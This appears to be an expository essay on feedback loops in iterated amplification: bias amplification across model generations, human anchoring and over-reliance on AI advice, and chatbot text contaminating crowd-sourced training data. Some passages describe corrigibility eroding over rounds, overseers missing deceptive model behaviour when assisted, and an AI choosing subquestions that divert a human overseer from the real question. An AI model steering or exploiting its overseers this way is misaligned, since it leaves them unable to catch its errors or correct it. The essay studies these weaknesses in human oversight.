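*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that biases compound over generations of models. Models exaggerate the biases in their training data, people who work with them adopt those biases, and the resulting decisions flow back into the data for the next model. There is some evidence for each link. For the first, *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o showed a larger bias than human participants when judging people's competence from their faces, although the prompts had told it to go with its instincts when unsure. There is still no test of the whole chain, in which the exposed people's decisions train a model and new people then work with that model.

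*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tests longer loops with simulated people, in which a language model's own conclusion comes back to it as though other people had reached it independently. In each of three rounds, the model produces a report, and one to three simulated people repeat it without adding any evidence. More of them repeat it when the model is confident and they trust it highly, and a confident answer also raises their trust for the next round. A model that counts each repetition as new evidence will grow more confident in its first guess. Training models to give less weight to reports that repeat an earlier source reduced this drift and the later errors by 65% to 91%, averaged over 128 runs per model.

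H's notes and records could have this effect in an iterated scheme. For example, H might copy M1's estimate into the notes, and two colleagues might quote them. M2 would then find three apparently independent sources for a number that M1 made up. The simulation shows that the mechanism works and that training can weaken it. It does not show how strong the mechanism is in practice, because a formula determined how readily the simulated people repeated things.

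Some results with real people in the loop are more encouraging. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) summarises two experiments from the same year. Shiiku and colleagues found that AI-only networks lost diversity as their members revised one another's stories, while mixed networks of people and AI kept a better balance of creativity and diversity. Gaubert and colleagues found preliminary evidence that opinions were less polarised in mixed networks. People seem to have contributed something the models lacked, as one would hope H would. However, the diversity of stories is quite different from the soundness of a judgement.

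### Adding to old data or replacing it

Engineers who train M2 also have to decide whether to add H's assisted reports to those from round one or discard the earlier reports.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied how far a model's bias can drift when training data accumulate. In their example, some users of a photo-tagging model tag new photos by hand, others accept the model's tags, and engineers periodically retrain the model on everything posted so far. Each round adds m human-labelled examples and k model-labelled ones. They prove that if training never makes a model's bias exceed that of its data by more than δ, the model's bias never drifts more than δ·(m + k)/m from the original human level.

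The bound is δ divided by the human share of the new data, m/(m + k). The drift can therefore reach twice δ when there are equal numbers of model and human labels, and five times δ when there are four model labels to every human one. The toy recursion has the same limit, with e in place of δ, when w = 1, which is the uptake weight of a user who accepts every tag.

The main task is therefore to keep δ small, which depends on how the model chooses an answer when it is uncertain. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photos of female health workers who could equally well be doctors or nurses, in a dataset where two thirds of the labels say "nurse". A model that answers "nurse" two thirds of the time leaves the proportion unchanged. A model that always gives the most likely label will write "nurse" on every new photo, and the next dataset will have far too many nurses. The same thing happened with the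 sad faces, where random labels with a slight bias led the network to give one answer every time. If H puts food waste first in two reports out of three, an M2 that reproduces H's spread of answers is safer to train the next model on than an M2 that always puts it first.

The experiments support this. They started with a set of images, half of which showed dogs, and ran for 90 rounds of retraining. The share of images the model labeled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Overall accuracy improved throughout because the dataset was growing.

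The second experiment went much worse. For activities such as cooking, where 70% of the labels said the person was female, the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. The resulting δ of 20 points was large enough to make the bound useless. After 16 rounds, the figure had risen to 97% when most of the new labels came from models, and to 95% even when half came from people.

An experiment with GPT-2, a small language model, used the number of quotation marks as a rough sign of repetitive text. When the model sampled its words, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 per passage over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable passage, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which was more than the theorem would have allowed if its assumption about δ had held.

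Their formula can also be used to compare adding data with replacing it when no new human data arrive. Suppose the original human dataset is ten times the size of each round's addition, and every training run errs by δ in the same direction. If engineers keep all the data, the drift is at most about 1.7δ after ten rounds of additions and 3.4δ after a hundred. If they train each model only on its predecessor's labels, the drift is 11δ after ten rounds and 101δ after a hundred, or the measure's maximum if that is lower. Keeping all the data slows the drift's growth but does not stop it unless δ shrinks as the dataset grows.

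Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, found a similar difference in a simulation using hospital records of about 31,000 patients. Their model predicts which intensive-care patients will die. If it wrongly predicts death and the doctor believes it, the patient may receive painkillers instead of treatment and die. The next model then learns from that death as though the prediction had been right. To simulate this, they recorded some of the model's false alarms as deaths before each update.

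When the simulated doctors always followed the model, its rate of false alarms kept rising with each update. It rose fastest in models that learned only from the newest batch of records. Models that kept the original data worsened least. Refitting on the past year alone, which earlier research had recommended for keeping up with changes in the hospital's records system, was one of the worst choices. A model trained only once, on data up to 1997, did better than one updated every year with the feedback loop running, although yearly updates were clearly better without the loop.

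This remedy has drawbacks in an iterated scheme. The reports from round one are sound but thin. Keeping them in the training set pulls M5 back towards H's unaided judgement on spraying, but also towards H's unaided knowledge of agriculture. Fresh answers from unexposed people have the same drawback. M5 may also learn to distinguish assisted reports from unassisted ones. If assisted reports are longer and better sourced, M5 could imitate exposed H whenever the assignment calls for a long, well-sourced report, and the unexposed data would do little to correct this.

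### Hidden errors and the people who might catch them

The examples so far concern measurable biases. One forum critique of iterated amplification concerns a subtler quality, corrigibility, which means that a model keeps trying to do what its operator wants and never knowingly acts against it. The critic makes generous assumptions, including that participants always behave corrigibly and are immune to manipulation, but still expects corrigibility to erode.

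H makes decisions partly from memory, which the model can't access. Suppose H rejects a study because H remembers that its author once invented data. M2 learns from the rejection without that memory, so it has to infer a reason from the text, perhaps the study's small sample. An imitator of H's cooperative behaviour makes many such guesses, so it learns something close to cooperation without learning the idea behind it. Thousands of copies of M2 then assist H in the next round, each with the same slight misunderstanding, which takes a different form in each task. M3 learns from all of those forms and adds its own misunderstandings.

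Designers could have several copies vote on each answer, so that an occasional mistake is outvoted. The critic replies that voting removes only mistakes that most copies would detect, so it keeps each model close to the recent ones but doesn't correct a drift they all share. The critic likens the process to a random walk in many dimensions, with a great many extremely small steps.

This drift is less alarming if the steps are random, because errors in random directions partly cancel. After ten rounds at w = 1, the typical drift is about 3.2 times e, compared with 10 times e if every error points the same way. At w = 0.9, it levels off at about 2.3 times e instead of 10 times e. The larger figures apply if every model misreads H's reasons in the same way, for example by mistaking H's distrust of one author for a dislike of small samples. The critic doesn't estimate w or the size of the steps,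 so we can't tell from the argument whether the drift would matter after six rounds or only after six thousand.

People may correct some of the errors they see, which would lower w. The hospital simulations by Adam and colleagues (2020) give this some support, since doctors who often doubted the model's false alarms greatly reduced the damage. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), by the same team, compared a model with a 20% false-alarm rate, where half the errors were kept out of the next dataset, with a model with a 10% rate, where none were. About the same number of errors reached the next dataset in each case, but the first model deteriorated considerably less.

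They attribute this to which errors remain. Making the model more cautious removes only its borderline false alarms and leaves its most confident ones. In the simulation, people caught errors at random, including the confident ones. That favours having H check a random sample of M1's claims rather than only those M1 presents as doubtful.

Real people, however, are more likely to catch large errors than small ones. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* describes hiring experiments in which participants worked with a racially biased AI system. They mirrored its preferences almost exactly when the bias was moderate, and pushed back only when it was extreme and obvious. In the recursion, this amounts to a w near 1 for small errors and a much lower w for large ones. If H passes on everything up to a deviation of 6 and removes any excess, an error that grows by 1 each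 round will stop at 7. This is much better than endless growth, but the error stays about as large as it can be without anyone noticing. The limit may also rise if H comes to see what M5 writes as normal.

Omissions are harder to catch than mistakes. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) examines clinical annotation, in which medical experts mark up doctors' notes to make training data. If the experts rely on a model's suggested labels, the next model will learn from those suggestions. The paper's subtitle states the finding as "Domain Experts Mediate Model Errors but Take Less Initiative". H might likewise cross out a bad entry in M1's list of climate interventions but fail to add one that M1 left out. M2 would then learn a list with fewer mistakes but the same gap, and H would start round three from M2's list.

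Engineers' usual measurements may miss the drift because they tend to compare a model with the latest data. In the 2020 simulation, the model's false alarms multiplied while a standard score for how well it ranked patients by risk stayed level. The 2022 paper warns that a model can even seem to improve when engineers judge it by labels it helped produce. It also points out that a silent trial, in which a hospital runs a model without showing doctors its predictions, can't reveal the problem, because the loop only starts once doctors read the predictions.

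Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning*, describe the extreme case. They follow the gap between a model's predictions and the answers people then give. If people use the predictions heavily and stick closely to them, the whole distribution of gaps can shrink towards zero. In one illustration, a typical gap of 5 shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of steps, reaching 0.5 by the tenth step. In the opposite case, the gaps spread out without limit, which is easy to notice.

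The gap between M6's answers and H's could be zero because M6 has learned H's judgement well or because H has come to answer as M6 does. A gap of zero is supposed to mean that an imitator has succeeded, but the measured error alone is not enough to tell which of these happened.

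## How seeing an AI answer first shifts a person's answer

To tell whether H has started to answer like M6, engineers need the answer H gave before seeing M6's. Psychologists who study advice have for decades recorded people's answers before and after they receive it. Their results, along with newer ones on AI advice, provide a rough estimate of the uptake weight and suggest what raises it.

Suppose H would give 4% of the climate budget to spraying when working alone, but writes 8% after seeing M1's suggestion of 12%. Several processes could produce that shift, and none requires M1 to intend anything, so a printed table of numbers could have the same effect.

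H may have started from 12% and adjusted downwards, but not far enough. This is anchoring, and it can happen even if H doesn't trust M1. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one.

Or H may have found the question tedious, remembered that M1 is usually right, and accepted more of its answer than H should have. Researchers call this over-reliance, or automation bias. It depends more on trust and effort than on the order in which H sees things. The term also covers omissions, where H overlooks a problem because M1 didn't flag it.

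Confirmation bias sets in later, while H is checking. H has already half accepted a large figure, so H looks up the benefits of spraying, reads three articles that mention some, and counts them as support for 12%, though they would support 4% just as well.

These processes need different remedies. Hiding M1's number until H has read the background should weaken anchoring. Making the number easier to check should reduce over-reliance, because H then saves less effort by skipping the check. Easier checking won't necessarily help with confirmation bias, which distorts how H checks.

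*Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw a high or low anchor either before or after reading background information, then made an estimate. Their estimates ended up about half of the way from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came first, and about two thirds of the way when it came after the background. The anchor therefore had more influence when people saw it first, whereas it would have had less if they simply favoured whatever they had read last.

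### Measuring uptake

Psychologists call the usual measure of uptake the weight of advice:

w = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

For H's spraying figure, w is (8 − 4)/(12 − 4) = 0.5. A value of 0 means that H ignored M1, and 1 means that H copied it. If H moves away from M1's figure and writes 2%, w is −0.25. If H goes past M1's figure and writes 14%, w is 1.25. Values outside 0 to 1 are uncommon, and many researchers cut them off at 0 and 1 before averaging. This simplifies the statistics but hides any w above 1, the condition under which inherited errors can grow without limit.

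*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) lists several earlier averages and adds its own from pathology. The forecasting figures below come from *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026).

| Who received the advice | Average uptake |
|---|---|
| People advised by other people, across many tasks | about 0.30 |
| People advised by an algorithm | about 0.45 |
| Family doctors estimating cancer risk with an AI | about 0.54 |
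| Pathology experts estimating tumour content with an AI | 0.51 |
| Forecasters advised by a personal AI | 0.41 |
| Forecasters advised by a human expert | 0.44 |

These numbers are only roughly comparable. In the same forecasting rounds, a fitted statistical model gave a weight of 0.55 for both the personal AI and the human expert, so the choice of formula affected the weight more than the choice of adviser did.

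Moving halfway towards advice makes sense when two people's estimates are equally good and their errors are independent, because the average will usually be better than either estimate. By that standard, people tend to give others' advice too little weight. But M2 learned from H, so its errors aren't independent of H's. Where M2 has copied one of H's mistakes, averaging their answers leaves the mistake in place, and H may feel surer of it because M2 gave the same answer.

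The pathology experiment shows that AI advice can improve answers on average and still do damage. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 specialists estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates visible. The AI was a working detector that was very accurate on about half of the images and far off on many of the others. Without a time limit, the specialists' average error fell from 13.6 percentage points alone to 11.7 with the AI.

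For one kind of genetic test, it only matters whether the share is above 25%. The specialists switched to the AI's side of that line in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and giving up a correct answer in 38. Uptake rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when the specialists had only ten seconds per image. People running a scheme that consults H thousands of times will be under pressure to hurry H in the same way.

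Some of this uptake may not be influence. Rosbach and colleagues used a version of the formula that ignores direction, so a specialist who moved from 40 down to 30 when the AI's estimate was 60 would score 0.25 despite moving away from the advice. The same person's estimates would also vary over two weeks without any AI, and no group repeated the task unaided to measure that variation.

### When people's labels move towards the model's

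Much training data consists of labels or text, so there is no numerical distance between answers to divide by. Researchers can instead count how often people's answers match the model's, with and without seeing its suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) did this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, with 410 annotators and over 7,000 annotations. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

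In the main experiment, annotators read excerpts from community discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines, and chose which of 20 themes applied to each. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Unaided groups chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had assigned. Groups that saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. One display identified the suggestions as AI-generated.

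Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against each set of human labels, as engineers do when they test a model. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model adds wrong labels or misses right ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, though its labels were the same both times. The score for Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators saw its suggestions instead of GPT-4's. For one theme, trust in community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

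Adam and colleagues warned that a model can appear to improve when it is judged by labels it helped produce, and the higher scores are an example. Such labels could also mislead anyone studying the discussions. Unaided annotators found 4 excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while annotators who had seen GPT-4's suggestions found 19.

These annotators weren't rushing. They spent about 78 seconds per excerpt with text suggestions and 54 without, although they also had to rate the suggestions. They failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the unaided group, and they felt more confident in their answers. The themes are open to interpretation, so the experiment can't show whether people recognised good suggestions or accepted poor ones. Some may even have learned from GPT-4's suggestions what a vaguely worded theme was supposed to cover.

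Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a task with right answers. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse-gas figures from company reports, work that H might well do for the climate report. Each person saw ten tables, each with a figure labelled as coming from an AI. Beck and colleagues had prepared the figures by hand to control where the errors fell.

Beck and colleagues expected early impressions to last, but whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong made no meaningful difference to how people handled the next seven. Attitudes toward AI mattered more. Among the 1,230 people who had answered a survey a week earlier, those who liked AI and automation left more of the errors uncorrected. This is a correlation, though it held after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. It could be a problem when recruiting participants for an iterated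 scheme, because the people most willing to work with an AI all day may be the most inclined to leave its errors uncorrected.

People caught 82% of the figures with a mistyped digit and about 77% of those from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as a valid figure. If H is similar, M2 will inherit few of M1's typing mistakes but many of its conceptual ones.

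Some participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one, which led them to reject fewer figures. They accepted more wrong figures but also changed fewer that were already right. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared in the fuller statistical analysis. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect either.

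AI advice can also discourage people from admitting ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this even when the advice was wrong, and raising the stakes didn't significantly change the effect. After reading M1's reply, H may answer a question that H would have left open when working alone. M2 then learns to answer it too, from data that don't record H's doubt.

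### Deference that looks like judgement

Amplification needs H both to accept M1's good advice and to notice when M1 is wrong. In an early test that looked promising, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, let people talk to an unreliable chatbot while they answered difficult questions. They did better than either people or the chatbot alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that tactics such as cross-examining the chatbot had helped.

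*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the transcripts and proposes a simpler explanation for some of the gain. On a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before answering correctly and 5.6 before answering incorrectly. They did best when they sent none. This suggests that many people answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the chatbot's answer.

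That strategy can score higher than either partner alone, even if H never scrutinizes the chatbot's answers. Suppose H knows the answers to 50 of 100 questions, each with four options, and the chatbot is right on 70% of any set of questions. H alone would score about 62 by guessing at the rest, and the chatbot alone would score 70. Together they would score 85, because H answers 50 correctly and the chatbot answers 35 of the other 50 correctly. But H has caught none of the chatbot's errors on questions that H couldn't already answer. Once a later chatbot correctly answers every question that H knows, H adds nothing to the score.

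The transcripts don't prove that people worked this way, because hard questions tend to produce both longer conversations and more wrong answers, whatever strategy people use. Recchia and colleagues also found no such pattern in a second test, which used long stories that people had no time to read in full. Prior knowledge would have been little use in that test.

Their own main experiment gave people much more opportunity to check the AI's answers. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 two-option questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first estimated how likely each option was to be right. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were usually but not always right, and did about 20 minutes of online research before giving a final judgement. Half also got a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to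 help them evaluate its answer.

The lists didn't improve accuracy. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people without them and 75% for GPT-4 alone. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts later judged that only 39% of the items on its lists were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Some said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and had taken this as support. Recchia and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias, but laypeople may also have been unable to find or recognise the contrary evidence in 20 minutes. A group that did its research before seeing any answer would have helped to separate these explanations, but everyone saw GPT-4's answer first. Either would be bad in an iterated scheme, because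 H would pass on M1's error with more confidence than before, and anyone reviewing H's reasoning would see a conscientious check.

Two larger studies separate questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had low confidence and showed people its two most likely answers. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. The suggestions therefore did no measurable harm, but they didn't clearly help people catch errors. People also tended to fix on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

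*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* reports a larger follow-up with 416 raters and 3,957 items, including deceptive behaviour by models and unsafe plans by AI agents. To reduce the influence of the model's top answer, the researchers showed up to three candidates in random order and hid the model's confidence. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5% for unaided committees of three raters and 61.7% for assisted ones. But assistance raised accuracy by 7.3 points where the model, Anthropic's Sonnet, was right, and lowered it from 36.7% to 20.6% where the model was wrong.

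Anchoring on the first item in a list can't fully explain this, because the order was random. In cases where the model's favourite was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right candidate only 11% of the time on one dataset and 16% on another, which is worse than chance. Something in the wrong answers, or in the short explanations that came with them, attracted the raters.

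The researchers treat these comparisons as observational, so part of the drop may reflect differences between the groups of raters. If the drop is real, it matters a lot for imitation, because the items that committees get right and the model gets wrong are a large part of what M2 could gain by learning from H rather than directly from M1. These made up 12.7% of all items for unaided committees and only about 7% for assisted ones.

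### Changing what people see, and when

One remedy is to show people the AI's evidence without its verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper, tested this with raters who judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. An AI fact-checker could search the web, quote evidence, explain its reasoning and give a verdict with a confidence score. The paper focused on 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was low and it was right only 60.5% of the time. One group of raters worked unaided, and nine others saw different parts or arrangements of the fact-checker's output.

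Unaided raters were right on 71.3% of the sentences that the AI fact-checker judged correctly and 61.5% of those it got wrong. With search results and quoted evidence, they were right on 79.3% and 64.0%, though the second improvement could be due to chance. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to 86% where the AI was right but fell significantly below the unaided level where it was wrong. Withholding the reasoning and verdict therefore lowered accuracy by about 7 points where the AI was right, but avoided the harm where it was wrong. Showing raters two opposing arguments, each with its own verdict, neither helped nor harmed them.

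The team got its best overall result by accepting the AI's verdict when its confidence was high and sending the other sentences to raters who saw only evidence. This method was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

H can more easily use a quotation to check whether a sentence is accurate than to decide how much risk the spraying plan should impose on people not yet born. The AI also chooses the quotations, so it can mislead H by leaving things out. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking an answer took less effort than solving the task from scratch.

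A more direct remedy for anchoring is to have people answer before they see the AI's answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's findings alongside the X-ray, and the other recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing them. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They rarely revised their provisional diagnosis, and they took no longer to complete the task than the other group.

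The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so discounting its findings made them less accurate. But the radiologists who saw the findings at once were only marginally more accurate, because they also adopted the AI's errors. Those who answered first were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. They may have avoided anchoring on the AI partly by anchoring on their own first answers.

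Results elsewhere are mixed. *AI Watchdog* reports that in one-off decisions, designs that make people commit to an answer or that withhold information reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But three such designs failed in an experiment in which 373 people predicted violence by psychiatric patients. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that these designs also often make a system less usable and less satisfying.

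Another advantage of answering first in iterated training is that it leaves a record of what H thought before seeing M2's answer. Engineers could use it to compute w for every question and decide whether to train M2 on H's first answer or the final one. But this only works if H can form an answer without M2. H can say how much risk seems acceptable before consulting M2, but can't compare every agricultural policy beforehand, which is why H wants M2's help.

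Designers could also show help only where the AI is confident, so that H would mostly see correct answers and think unaided about the rest. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* tests a similar method, in which Gemini split each task into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the others for the rater. Overall accuracy was 64.5%, compared with 62.5% for unaided raters. But where Gemini was wrong, accuracy was 21.8%, compared with 36.2% unaided. On one dataset, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, which left raters with little to do but review its answers.

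This approach works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to correctness. DeepMind's fact-checker was fairly well calibrated, meaning it was right about as often as its confidence implied. But on Xu and colleagues' deception tasks, the model's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. Even with good calibration, H still sees the AI's most confident errors, as the doctors did in the hospital simulations.

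Xu and colleagues also tried splitting tasks between people and the model, and found a problem that better confidence scores wouldn't fix. When given a conversation about gardening, the model wrote subtasks about gardening and none about the real question, which was whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. People who worked from these subtasks did no better at detecting deception. If M2 chooses H's subquestions, as Christiano and colleagues expect a very capable model could, H may give sound answers that don't address the main question of the assignment.

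### From one session to many rounds

Most of these people worked with a fixed model for a short time, and nobody trained a new model on their answers and brought them back to work with it. Their average uptake of around 0.4 to 0.5 would make inherited errors fade over successive rounds if it applied to every question. But the average combines questions where people kept their own answer with questions where they copied the AI's, and an error that people copy in full every round doesn't fade.

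A later wave of DeepMind's study, with raters from the same pool, provides some evidence over a longer period. Unaided raters were right on 82.7% of the full set of sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. Quoted evidence no longer helped on the low-confidence sentences, and raters who saw the fact-checker's full output were now significantly less accurate than those working alone.

Encouragingly, a pool of people who had spent time on the task, sometimes with AI help, became better at judging without assistance. The cause is unclear. It could be practice, weaker raters dropping out, or people picking up good habits from the evidence they had seen. The result is less encouraging for anyone choosing a form of assistance, because a design that helps in round one may be useless or harmful by round three. In an iterated scheme the assistant would also change, and M3 would have learned from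 the same people it was assisting.

It is also unclear how much exposure it takes to change the answers people give before they see any advice. Three misleading figures had no lasting effect in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, whereas Glickman and Sharot's participants drifted towards the network's bias over 300 trials. Repetition, the task, or both may explain the difference, since people could reread the emissions tables but saw the faces only briefly. If months of reading shift H's first answers, asking H to answer before seeing M6's reply will protect less than it did in the radiology experiment, and the value of w that engineers compute from those answers will not include the influence the first five rounds had on H.

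## When recorded human answers contain AI text

H can pass on a model's habits without being persuaded of anything. The experiments on AI advice don't cover this case, because they assume people write their own answers, even if the advice has swayed them. Suppose H is short of time, has no opinion about rice farming, and changes two words of M1's paragraph on the subject before pasting it into the climate report. M2 will learn to write that paragraph as though it were H's work. In the toy recursion, w is close to 1 for that paragraph, whatever H believes.

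AI text can get into recorded human answers because participants use a chatbot without saying so, because the scheme provides them with an AI-written draft, or because years of reading AI text have changed how they write.

### Participants who use a chatbot without saying so

People paid by the task can earn more per hour if a chatbot does the work. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* reports that people who label AI training data share tips in private WhatsApp groups, including how to have existing AI models do the labelling.

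*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how often crowd workers submit AI text. The researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, a dollar to summarise the abstract of a medical paper. They already had summaries of the same abstracts that people had written before ChatGPT existed, and they had ChatGPT write 320 more. They trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart, and it was right about 99% of the time on examples held back from training. Of 46 new summaries, the classifier rated 21 as more likely than not to be synthetic and 15 as at least 98% likely to be, which gave an estimate that 33% to 46% of the summaries were synthetic.

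Keystroke logs provided a partial check on the classifier. Workers had typed five of the summaries from start to finish, and the classifier flagged none of them. General-purpose detectors did worse on this task. GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught only six of ten summaries by ChatGPT. But the classifier's 99% accuracy is for unedited ChatGPT output, and it may well have missed AI-written summaries that workers had reworded.

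A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran the task on Prolific, a platform for researchers (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). They estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used a language model. In a second experiment with 720 workers, they asked some not to use one, and made it harder for some by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste. A direct request combined with either obstacle cut the estimate from 28% to 16%. There was strong evidence, such as leftover text from ChatGPT's web page, that 31 workers had used a language model, but only 11 of them admitted it afterwards.

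Later estimates vary widely, partly because researchers look for different signs. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, logged what people copied and pasted during a survey about drones and privacy. They flagged anyone who both copied a passage from the survey and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, anyone who pasted at least once per open question, and anyone who admitted using AI. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* looked for pasted text and for answers too long for the number of keys pressed. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a detector that Prolific built to recognise surveys completed by AI.

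| Study | Date and source of participants | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | June 2023, Mechanical Turk | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | July 2023, Prolific | 33–35% |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | May–July 2025, Prolific | about 9% |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025, Prolific | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025, Mechanical Turk | 84% |
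| Retraction Watch | Published April 2026, 12 survey suppliers | under 1% |
| Retraction Watch | Published April 2026, Mechanical Turk | about 16% |

The lower figures for Prolific in 2025 may reflect different tasks and different signs of AI use, rather than people there giving up chatbots. Summarising a medical abstract is tedious and easy to hand to a chatbot, whereas a five-minute survey mostly collects opinions. Logs of copying and pasting miss someone who photographs the question and uses the reply for only one or two answers, and they wrongly flag someone who drafts everything in a word processor. When Stanford Graduate School of Business researchers surveyed about 800 Prolific users, nearly a third reported using language models in some of their survey work, though fewer than 10% did so very frequently.

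The two recent figures for Mechanical Turk probably measure different things. In a test, Prolific's detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI systems, with no false alarms on 124 completed by people. The test didn't cover people who paste in a few answers, which is mostly what Xu and Malkin were looking for. The study's lead researcher thought the flagged responses came from older scripted bots, because real chatbots did much better on the same questions. Prolific funded the study and hasn't released the detector, so nobody outside the company can verify the result, as the political scientist Sean Westwood objected. Xu and Malkin couldn't confirm their figure either. Two people who read the answers without using the logs disagreed with the core signs in 17 cases, judging 11 flagged participants genuine and suspecting 6 who weren't flagged.

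Many researchers rely on writing style to judge whether an answer is AI-generated. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from online workers said they had seen AI-generated responses. The sign they mentioned most often was an AI-like writing style.

Engineers can't count on quality checks to remove AI text, because it often scores better than human text. In the 2023 Prolific experiment, the summaries classed as synthetic kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31% for the others. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, the flagged participants outperformed the rest by up to 1.5 standard deviations. If engineers keep only the best reports for training M2, they may select for participants who let a chatbot write theirs. Xu and Malkin found that flagged participants did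 worse on one check, a simple comprehension question. Only 67% of them passed, compared with 91% of the others, perhaps because they clicked through the multiple-choice questions without reading them.

The pasted answers also differed in content. Unflagged participants asked for drone operators to delete their data nearly three times as often as flagged participants. The flagged answers covered more themes but were more alike. A model trained on the whole set would learn opinions about privacy generated by a chatbot along with those of people.

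Pasted AI answers weaken the remedy of collecting some data from people who haven't read any earlier model's output. In the toy recursion with w = 1 and e = 1, making 20% of the data unexposed held the long-run error at 5. If 8% of those people secretly pasted answers that shared the current model's errors, the limit would rise to about 5.4. If 84% did, it would rise to about 31. These figures are pessimistic because an outside chatbot would have somewhat different errors, but they show that the remedy depends heavily on where engineers recruit.

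Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI and flagged none of them for using it, so asking may be enough with a good participant pool. Their attempt to prevent AI use on Mechanical Turk by disabling copy and paste was less successful. At least 27% of participants still seemed to have used a language model, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

### Drafts that the scheme supplies

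An iterated scheme may openly give H a draft by M2 to edit. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar setup, in which 1,506 people were asked to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the posts, and the writers filled in a survey about their own attitudes.

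The assistant shifted both the posts and the writers' answers to the survey. Only the survey result suggests that it changed anyone's mind, and since the survey came after the writing, some people may have answered in line with what they had just written. But a model trained to imitate the posts would pick up the assistant's slant even if the assistant had no lasting effect on the writers' views.

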